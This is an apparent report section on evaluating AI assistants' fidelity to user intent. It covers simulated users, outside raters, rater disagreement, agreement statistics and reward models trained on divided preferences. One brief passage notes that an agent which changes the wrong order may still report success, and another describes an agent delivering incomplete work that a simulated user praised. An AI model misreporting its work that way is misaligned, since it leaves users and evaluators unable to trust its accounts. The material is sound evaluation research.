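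In this study, the later verdict is the better evidence of what the user originally wanted. The researchers assigned the requirement at the start and it never changed, so buyers learned only whether the product met it. The same would be true of a user who approves a tidy workbook without checking it properly and discovers a week later that it lacks rows they had always wanted to keep.

Outside such cases, a later verdict can reflect things unrelated to the request. Suppose 100 people ask for a reliable television, and an assistant truthfully recommends one that works for 95% of buyers. Five will end up with a broken television and may rate the assistant poorly, even though it understood what they wanted. Other users, like the bookkeeper who wanted her rows back, may have changed their minds or learned something that altered what they wanted. If so, their first verdict better records what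 they originally meant.

An evaluator who asks only "Are you satisfied?" can't separate these cases. The evaluator could also ask later whether the assistant did what the user wanted at the time, whether the user would want the same thing now, and what has changed. Knowing the outcome can distort users' memory of what they wanted, so the evaluator should also record the user's wishes before the work starts.

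## Outside raters and simulated users in place of the user

Evaluators often cannot ask users what they wanted, because many requests in benchmarks come from anonymous people and some have no real user behind them. Evaluators therefore rely on stand-ins. An outside rater reads a finished exchange and judges it on the user's behalf. A simulated user takes part in the exchange and, in some tests, also judges it at the end.

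### Users' verdicts and outsiders' verdicts

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared users' judgements with those of outside annotators. Most benchmarks at the time used only outsiders' judgements. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four language models, including three versions of GPT-3, to chat, answer quiz questions, solve crosswords, summarise texts or write metaphors. For summaries, users and outside annotators disagreed about how well the models performed.

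Users' own ratings can also be wrong. On all five crosswords, players rated a model called TextDavinci the most helpful, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one and did significantly worse on another. Players with the smaller TextBabbage filled in the fewest correct letters, yet rated it slightly more helpful than the two remaining models. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident mistakes misled people. For example, TextBabbage named the United States as the winner of the 2018 World Cup.

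An outsider with the solved crossword can judge the accuracy of the answers better than the player can, but doesn't know whether the player enjoyed the puzzle. One player thought it might be less fun if the AI gave all the answers. Similarly, an outsider can check the totals in a cleaned-up spreadsheet, but only the user knows whether she wanted to keep the duplicate rows.

Outsiders also disagree with each other. For Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They rated 18 qualities from the point of view of the person looking for a film, and about five people rated each conversation. The reliability of their average rating is

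reliability = D / (D + (R + E)/k)

D is the variance between conversations, R is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, E is the remaining variance, and k is the number of raters. For satisfaction, reliability was 0.30 with one rater and 0.69 with five. For how human the recommender seemed, it was 0.12 with one rater and 0.41 with five. By this formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take 21 raters for satisfaction and 66 for humanness.

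More raters make the average more stable, but not necessarily closer to the user's opinion. Suppose an assistant deletes duplicate rows from a bookkeeper's workbook and describes it as clean. Five outsiders who read the conversation may all approve, because none knows that she wanted the rows. The formula counts a mistake that all the raters share as part of D, so such a mistake can even raise the reliability. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the original film seekers, so they couldn't measure these mistakes.

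The outsiders' ratings of how well the recommender understood the seeker also correlated closely with their ratings of accuracy, usefulness and ease of use. The outsiders may have formed one general impression of each conversation and based all these ratings on it. If so, an outside rating of "understood the user" is a poor measure of whether the system understood the user's intent in particular.

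### Raters with different information

*PersonaCUABench* compares raters who have different information, although all its users are simulated. It starts with 74 web tasks, such as hiring a freelancer or booking a trip. GPT-5.6 Terra plays 44 invented people, four for each type of task. Given a person's profile and the original instruction, it makes the request in that person's words. The agent sees only the conversation. Across nine models, average task completion was 69% with the original instructions and 44% with the simulated users' requests.

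After each run, the simulated user rates its satisfaction from 1 to 5. A second copy of GPT-5.6 Terra acts as an outside judge. It also sees the original instruction, but it is prompted to judge the agent by what the person said and who they are. On 22 of the tasks, two human annotators also gave ratings and were told not to consult the original task.

| Annotators compared with | Identical ratings | Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) |
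|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 37% and 38% | 0.44 and 0.37 |
| Outside automated judge | 49% and 58% | 0.52 and 0.60 |

The human outsiders agreed more with the automated judge than with the simulated user. An evaluator who checked the judge only against other outsiders would therefore overestimate how well it matches the user. Since the judge and the simulated user had both seen the original task, the gap between them may come from the standards they applied rather than what they knew.

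The simulated user's ratings correlated more strongly with task scores than the judge's did (0.59 versus 0.33 on information tasks). But some of this advantage comes from how the comparison is set up, because the scores measure success at the original instruction, which the simulated user treats as its own wishes.

Knowing the full instruction can also make a rater worse. In 138 of the runs that lost points, the simulated user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent had correctly stopped before the final step. The simulated user at first considered the task done in 62% of these runs. After seeing that nothing on the website had changed, it considered the task done in only 7%, and its average rating fell from 3.69 to 1.86. Someone who asks to review an offer before it is sent shouldn't be disappointed that it hasn't been sent, but the simulated user's instruction still called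 for sending it.

### The Sim2Real study

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that customer with people. Their 451 participants covered 165 tasks three times over, talking to an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Each participant read a description of a customer's goal, played that customer and then rated the agent. The researchers ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

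Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behaviour: the style of the messages, the information they contain, how the user clarifies things, and how the user reacts to errors. Each is an average over simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If the simulator's count is M and the human count is H, the score for that count is

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

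GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The sixth comes from the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human users:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

The tasks fall into groups of similar difficulty. Group b contains n_b of the N tasks, and p is the agent's success rate in that group. An ECE of 0.1 becomes a score of 90.

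| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Task outcomes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |

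The first row compares groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator but scored 16.7 points below people. About 42% of that gap comes from style, including politeness and the use of dashes. For a test of intent, style probably matters less than whether the simulator gives away facts that the agent should have to ask for. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family.

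In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant gave only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, and answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences, confirmed which item to return and how to refund it, and finished in three turns.

Such cooperation probably makes the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically for user simulation or human-like behaviour, including UserLM-8B, than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to these models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions, so a success rate close to the human one wouldn't by itself show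 that a simulator is realistic.

The simulators' ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1, the simulator studied most closely, overrated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting the same amount from every rating wouldn't correct the bias.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's check, which compares the final database with the expected one. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the check, which can reject a valid alternative solution. But participants judged from the conversation and traces of the agent's work, and an agent that changes the wrong order may still report success. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues'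 experiment were similarly satisfied until they learned what they had bought. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the participants or the check was right.

### Different simulators and different people

Changing the simulated user can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran all 115 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer changed both the agent and the simulated user, a nine-point improvement could therefore come entirely from the change of simulated user.

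Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which they set by counting how many of five runs succeeded with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer. This selection fixed the average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

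This average gap is modest, but the gaps at individual levels of simulated success are larger and run in both directions. On tasks the agent had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Part of the first gap may be due to chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Chance explains the second gap less well, but each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

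The simulator also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English (ECE 11.7 percentage points) and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, or AAVE (ECE 20.3 points). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was 19 points, although the AAVE group had only 22 participants. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Testing the agent with a single simulated customer would not reveal the dialect gap.

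### When the simulated user knows everything

Tests of clarifying questions usually give the simulated user the full specification. For example, the prompt in *PersonaCUABench* describes the original instruction as a complete checklist of what would satisfy the user, and tells the model playing the user to answer questions truthfully from it. The opening request may be vague, but the specification already contains every missing detail.

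In the spreadsheet task, an agent that asks about duplicates and follows the answer would pass every time. But suppose that of 100 real users, 50 know what they want, 30 have never thought about duplicates, and 20 want the rows deleted because they mistake them for typing errors. The agent would serve the first 50 well, but for the others, a better agent might explain the choice, check the payment records or move the rows to a second sheet. The test can't distinguish the two agents, because its simulated user always knows the answer and is never mistaken. Dai and colleagues' simulator partly solves this problem, because it can reply that the user has no preference yet.

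A simulated user may also invent a preference when its specification doesn't cover the agent's question. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of simulated users' answers added details absent from the original task, and 9% conflicted with it. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, even when the instruction was complete, its success rate on tasks that involved taking action fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In the five failures, the simulated user had added a constraint, such as asking the agent to confirm by message before hiring someone. A person with no preference might have told the agent to use its own judgement.

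How cooperative a simulated user is also affects its verdict. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that asked for a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files for the logo and banner. Another supplied only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback did not show that the second agent had left part of the work undone.

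### Making simulated users more realistic

The simplest fix is to change the simulator's instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

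Another approach is to calibrate the simulator on human replies, as Tang and colleagues did when they matched how often people rejected a wrong plan without stating the missing fact. But a simulator can match that rate and still omit facts for different reasons than people do. People may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters, while a simulator may leave out facts at random. An agent could overcome random omissions by repeating its question, but that wouldn't help with people who don't know the answer. An evaluator can check for this problem by calibrating the simulator on one set of conversations and testing it on different people and tasks.

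The evaluator also needs a measure that detects bad simulators. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested such measures in November 2026. They built simulated users from real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, games and other projects. They ran each simulated user normally and then with one of ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal or favouring a particular agent. A useful measure should score the faulty version lower.

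Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. It compares averages over many conversations, so it can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal in an otherwise normal way. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but the researchers had also chosen the faults. They counted a fault as detected if any one measure in a set fell reliably, which favours sets with many measures.

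Detecting a fault by comparing many pairs of conversations is also easier than recognising a single bad conversation. For faults that affect individual users, the researchers looked for a cut-off that would let through only 5% of faulty conversations, but even with their best measure it kept just 10% of the sound ones. Ending conversations too early even raised some scores, because the undamaged simulator talked longer than real users did.

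They then used 351 real sessions to compare six simulators on how well they ranked nine agents, reproduced general patterns of behaviour and preserved each user's goals, constraints and personality. A simulator running on Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall score, 70 out of 100. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.44 with the ranking based on real users' reactions, which means the two agreed on the order of about 26 of the 36 pairs of agents. An older simulator design running on GPT-5 mini behaved less like the real users but matched their ranking on about 30 pairs. An evaluator who only wants to rank agents might therefore prefer the older design. However, the same language model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so errors it made on both could have inflated the agreement.

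It is also unclear how a faithful simulated user should behave when the real user was undecided. In one session, a beginner rejected an agent's first idea for a YouTube channel and then chose alternate history. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead, and the researchers' automated judge recorded a major change of goal. But the beginner had settled on alternate history only during the conversation, introducing it with "I like that idea", and might have chosen another topic if the suggestions had been different. If the judge penalises every such difference, the best-scoring simulators will be those that treat the final choice as what the user wanted from the start.

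Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then asking people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. The evaluator should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators. This comparison would reveal a simulator that favours one agent over another, if the people are a good substitute for real users.

### People playing an assigned part

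The participants in both τ-bench studies were stand-ins too. A participant told to return an air purifier may never have owned one, and loses nothing if the agent refunds the wrong item. Participants also received written goals, so the studies still left out people who haven't decided what they want. The index of 92.7 for people measures only how closely one group of role-players resembled another, not their resemblance to real customers.

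Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had played their part badly or answered the survey carelessly. They tested this filter on 51 conversations that one of them had labelled, and it rejected six of the 40 that the labeller had accepted. Some filtering is necessary with paid participants, but it may also remove impatient or confused people, whose behaviour simulators already reproduce poorly. All the participants lived in the United States, and nearly nine in ten spoke English as their main language.

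Real sessions, like those that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used, avoid role-playing, but the evaluator usually has to infer the verdict from what the user typed. Evaluators could instead recruit people who already have a spreadsheet to clean up, record what they want before the agent starts, and let them inspect the result. Their wishes would be real, and a separate check could catch errors they overlooked. But each person would bring a different workbook, so a fair comparison of two agents would need many more participants.

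## Disagreement between raters and the single correct label

People who judge the same output often disagree. Many evaluations keep only the majority label, the one most raters chose, and treat it as the correct answer. In the example of 100 users, 60 want only the formatting tidied (reading A) and 40 also want duplicate rows deleted (reading B), so the majority label is A. An evaluator who keeps only that label can't tell whether the other 40 made a mistake or wanted something else.

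### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree for several reasons. One may click the wrong button by mistake. Another may mark a workbook down as a matter of taste, because they dislike its header colour, or as a matter of values, because they think nobody should delete financial records. If the instructions say only to pick "the better file", raters have to decide for themselves whether that means the tidier one or the safer one. Even raters who agree on all of this may disagree about what the user meant by "clean up".

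An evaluator can correct errors by checking the work and can rewrite unclear instructions, but checking won't remove disagreement that comes from raters' different tastes, values or readings of the request.

Raters can also disagree with themselves, as participants did in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

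### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can be misleading because raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each chose labels at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

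Suppose two raters label 100 clean-up requests as A or B. Each picks A for 60 of them, and they agree on 70. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so kappa is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The 30 disagreements could be rating mistakes or requests that people read in two ways. Kappa is the same in both cases because the formula uses only how often the raters agreed and how often each chose each label.

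Kappa can also be low when raters rarely disagree. If two raters each pick A for 90 of 100 requests and agree on 82, chance agreement is also 0.82 and kappa is zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated summaries of legal reasoning, raters gave identical marks for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. The result also depends on how chance agreement is defined. One definition in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* treats it as the agreement expected if each rater tossed a fair coin, which would raise the result in the first example from zero to 0.64.

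Rating instructions alone can greatly change measured agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
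|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

High agreement among raters with detailed guidelines shows that they applied the same rule, but the rule may still be wrong. An evaluator could get near-perfect agreement on the spreadsheet task by telling raters that "clean up" never includes deleting rows, even though 40 of the 100 users would want their duplicates deleted.

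### Separating errors from different readings

An evaluator has to collect more than labels to find out why raters disagree. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

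Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations when they checked them. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed explanations that their own writers had rejected. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Even then, sentence pairs had an average of 1.28 labels, so some still had more than one.

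The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of error than the rise to 0.69, because removing whatever other people reject will raise agreement even if it removes a sound minority reading. But persuasion may explain part of the rise to 0.50, since annotators saw the other explanations before judging their own. The researchers chose sentence pairs that had divided earlier raters, so most datasets probably contain less disagreement than this one.

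In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a single correct label makes sense for a task. They model how likely one rater is to accept another's label, and estimate how much this depends on the item, on each of the two raters, and on the pairing. If most of the variation is between items, some items are hard for everyone and a single answer is plausible. If certain pairs of raters keep accepting each other's labels, they probably share an interpretation. For example, raters who think "clean up" includes deletion should show up as such a group. The test needs the same raters to judge many of the same items, so it can't be used on benchmarks that hire new raters for each item.

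### Ten causes of divided preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreement about chatbot replies, mostly to requests from real users. They used two datasets that developers use to train and test models:

- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four people compared each pair and said which reply was better, by how much, or that it was a tie.
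- **HelpSteer2** has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people gave each reply a separate score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's two scores as a preference.

Zhang and colleagues called a pair of replies divided if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, so they had to obtain the individual ratings from its creators.

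They read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
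| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How to treat a possibly harmful request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
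| Errors | Whether a reply has a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply was an introduction in the role of a server, and the other was a command prompt ready for input. Both are reasonable ways to play the part.

The 20% to 22% covers only pairs in which the two replies follow different readings. Several other rows involve facts that the request left out. Someone who asks what "Schrodinger's cat" means hasn't said how much physics they know, so a rater choosing between a technical and a simple explanation has to guess. Better information about the user could therefore probably resolve a larger share of the disagreements. This fits the finding by Malaviya and colleagues that raters tend to agree more when they have such context.

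Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence supports this only moderately. They inferred the causes by reading the replies, without asking the raters, so a pair could look like a disagreement about verbosity when a careless rater had just happened to pick the longer reply. The samples were also small. As a check, three of the researchers labelled the causes for 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about the causes.

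### What reward models learn from divided items

Developers use preference data to train reward models, which score replies so that a chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. The most common kind, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each reply a single reward. As in the Boltzmann model of choice, the wider the gap between two rewards, the more likely people are to prefer the reply with the higher reward.

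Suppose 100 raters compare two spreadsheet workbooks and 60 prefer workbook A. If the developer trains a reward model on only the majority label, A always wins and the model learns to keep widening the gap between the two rewards. If the developer uses all 100 votes, the model learns a smaller gap, corresponding to a 60% chance that a rater prefers A. That gap would be the same whether the raters were strongly divided or all slightly preferred A.

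Reward models separated the two replies in a pair almost as decisively when raters were divided over which was better as when they agreed. One model, trained on combined ratings, predicted scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to satisfy one side of a divided group.

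Zhang and colleagues tried giving each reply a distribution of rewards, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The difference between two replies is then

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where ρ allows for people judging similar replies alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference is 0.3 in favour of workbook A. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 74% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 46% will prefer A, 34% will prefer B and only 20% will call a tie.

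The researchers measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen pair that raters disagreed on as more divided than one they agreed on. Guessing would score 50%. The single-reward models scored 40% to 49%, even when trained on every vote. The version with a mean and variance scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted people's choices about as accurately as the ordinary models. Another version, which predicted the share of people who would give each score from 1 to 5, scored 65% on HelpSteer2. Predicting a distribution helps, but a developer who relied on it to find divided items would still miss many.

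### Automated judges on divided items

Automated judges also often picked a winner when people were divided. A judge given a standard prompt for comparing replies named a winner in 73.8% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, though the judge named a winner in 65.0% of the most strongly divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues think a judge should call divided pairs ties, but this would also lose information, because a tie can mean either that both replies suit everyone or that each suits only some people.

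The judges also tended to mark down clarifying questions. On a set of underspecified requests, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for replies that asked for clarification. In WildBench, a benchmark of real requests, eight of the 50 tasks that the researchers' model rated most divisive were underspecified. In six of these eight, one of the competing models asked a clarifying question, and it lost in five.

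Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and some users do prefer an immediate answer. But the comparison is also unfair to questions because the judge scores the exchange after one reply. The score counts the delay caused by the question but not the better answer that might have followed.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing items on which raters disagree from general benchmarks. This makes sense for testing arithmetic or factual knowledge, but a test of intent fidelity would lose many of the requests that show whether an assistant notices that users want different things.

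### Who the raters are

The majority label also depends on which people the evaluator hires. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair of responses, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so about half the dataset has an "expert majority" only if the evaluator chooses a rule for breaking ties. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all items.

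To avoid such rules, Jha focused on 2,885 items on which each group was unanimous. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels to 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

Some of these reversals would occur even if the groups had the same opinions. If an evaluator draws two pairs of raters at random from the 100 spreadsheet users and both pairs are unanimous, they will name opposite workbooks 43% of the time. A modest number of items like this could produce the 9.2% without any difference in opinion between experts and crowdworkers. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers would show how much of the figure is due to chance, but MultiPref has only one such pair per item.

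Despite the reversals, both groups ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, and did the same for the six in MT-Bench. Jha argues that this is weak reassurance. Changing the group typically shifted the gap between two MultiPref models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points, and one neighbouring pair was only 0.8 points apart, which gave it a 38% chance of swapping places. If more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would change position rises from 28% with six models to 86% with ten and over 99.9% with 20. This calculation assumes that the shifts are independent across models, which can't really be tested with only six.

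Three automated judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. A claim that a judge agrees with people 80% of the time is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people.

### How the ground truth reverses the ranking

The table compares five assistants serving the 100 users to show how much the choice of ground truth can matter. It assumes that users know what they want and answer questions accurately. "Distance from the users' split" is the difference between the share of the assistant's delivered workbooks that are A workbooks and the 60% of users who want one.

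| Assistant's policy | Match with the majority label | Distance from the users' split | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver A | 100% | 40 points | 60 |
| Always deliver B | 0% | 60 points | 40 |
| Deliver A at random 60% of the time | 60% | 0 points | 52 |
| Ask, then deliver what the user chose | 60%, or 0% if the test ends at the question | 0 points | Up to 100 |
| Deliver both, clearly labelled | 0% if the key accepts only A | Not defined | Up to 100 |

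If responses are scored against the majority label, the best policy is to deliver A every time, even though 40 people get the wrong workbook. Asking users which one they want scores lower, even if the test supplies an answer, because the score falls each time the assistant correctly gives B to someone who wants it.

Scoring against the users' split gives the random policy a perfect score because it ignores who receives which workbook. The random assistant satisfies 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 people, eight fewer than always delivering A, and it deletes rows for 24 people who wanted to keep them. An assistant that asks produces the same overall split, and so gets the same score, but it gives each person the workbook they wanted.

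In general, if a share p of users holds the majority reading, always following it satisfies p of them. Choosing at random in proportion to the readings satisfies p² + (1 − p)². The loss is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

This is zero when users are evenly split or unanimous, and largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the split is 75–25.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims. A model can present every reasonable answer, adapt to a perspective that someone specifies, or give answers in the same proportions as a population. The paper recommends matching proportions for uses such as simulating a survey, but warns that the resulting randomness is unwelcome when a model's behaviour needs tight control. A user who wants one spreadsheet cleaned has no reason to want an assistant that picks its answer at random to match a population's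 proportions.

Counting satisfied users comes closest of the three scores to measuring intent fidelity, but it requires each user's own verdict. Raters' labels can replace those verdicts only if raters split between the two readings in roughly the same proportions as users do.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

Xu and Jurgens group the methods for learning from divided labels into three families. The oldest assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates how reliable each rater is. The probability of rater j's label for item i is

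p(y_ij | z_i, a_j)

where z_i is the true label and a_j describes the rater's tendency to make particular mistakes. This works well when some raters are careless. With the spreadsheet users, it would probably conclude that A is true and that the 40 who chose B are unreliable, then give them less weight on the next ambiguous request.

Another family trains a separate predictor for each rater on top of a shared model of the text. It can learn that one person nearly always wants duplicates removed, but it needs plenty of labels from that person. The third family represents each rater as a set of numbers, with similar numbers for people with similar habits. It can handle thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few items. Some of these models predict the full spread of labels for an item, which could help an assistant decide when to ask. If 98 of 100 people are likely to choose A, the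 assistant can usually go ahead, but it has good reason to check if the predicted split is 60–40.

Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods share information across raters without treating them all as identical. They also find that few methods represent ambiguity in the item or the instructions, because most attribute disagreement to differences between people. This is a serious gap for underspecified requests, because a model may learn that a particular rater tends to choose B without learning that "clean up" has two readings.

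Adding demographic information about raters has had mixed results, and people from the same group often disagree. Using language models to imitate different kinds of raters is cheaper, but the personas account for little of the variation between real people and can reproduce stereotypes. None of these methods determines whose views should count. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in the field report differences between groups without defining what a fair result would be.

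### The case for one label

Recording disagreement reliably takes many more raters than choosing a single label. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of raters per item, and cite a dataset that used 641 people for 15 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number of raters per item for comparing models on one safety dataset rises from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items.

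A fixed answer key makes it easy to compare this month's model with last month's. If the labels follow written guidelines, people outside the project can read the guidelines and object to them. When an item does have one right answer, majority voting reduces mistakes. If each rater is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this practice assumes a single truth where several answers may be plausible. In the spreadsheet example, neither answer is a mistake that voting could remove. A majority vote of three raters drawn at random from the 100 users would choose A only 65% of the time, so about one answer key in three would list B as correct. With 101 raters from the same population, the vote would choose A about 98% of the time, but an assistant that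 follows that label would still satisfy only 60 of the 100 users.

A single correct label is easiest to justify when the task is to apply a rule, such as a company's content policy. Röttger and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines for raters in such tasks, and collecting raters' individual opinions when studying what people believe. Measuring whether an AI did what the user meant is usually closer to the second case, because a guideline that defines what "clean up" means replaces the user's wishes with the evaluator's.

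Evaluators can store every rater's label and still publish the majority score for comparability. They can then calculate how many raters disagreed with the majority, which is impossible if they keep only the majority label. To limit the cost, they could collect three ratings for every item and recruit more raters only where those three disagree. This would still miss some divided requests, since three people drawn from a population split 60–40 all give the same answer 28% of the time.

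## Checking automated judges when several ratings are reasonable

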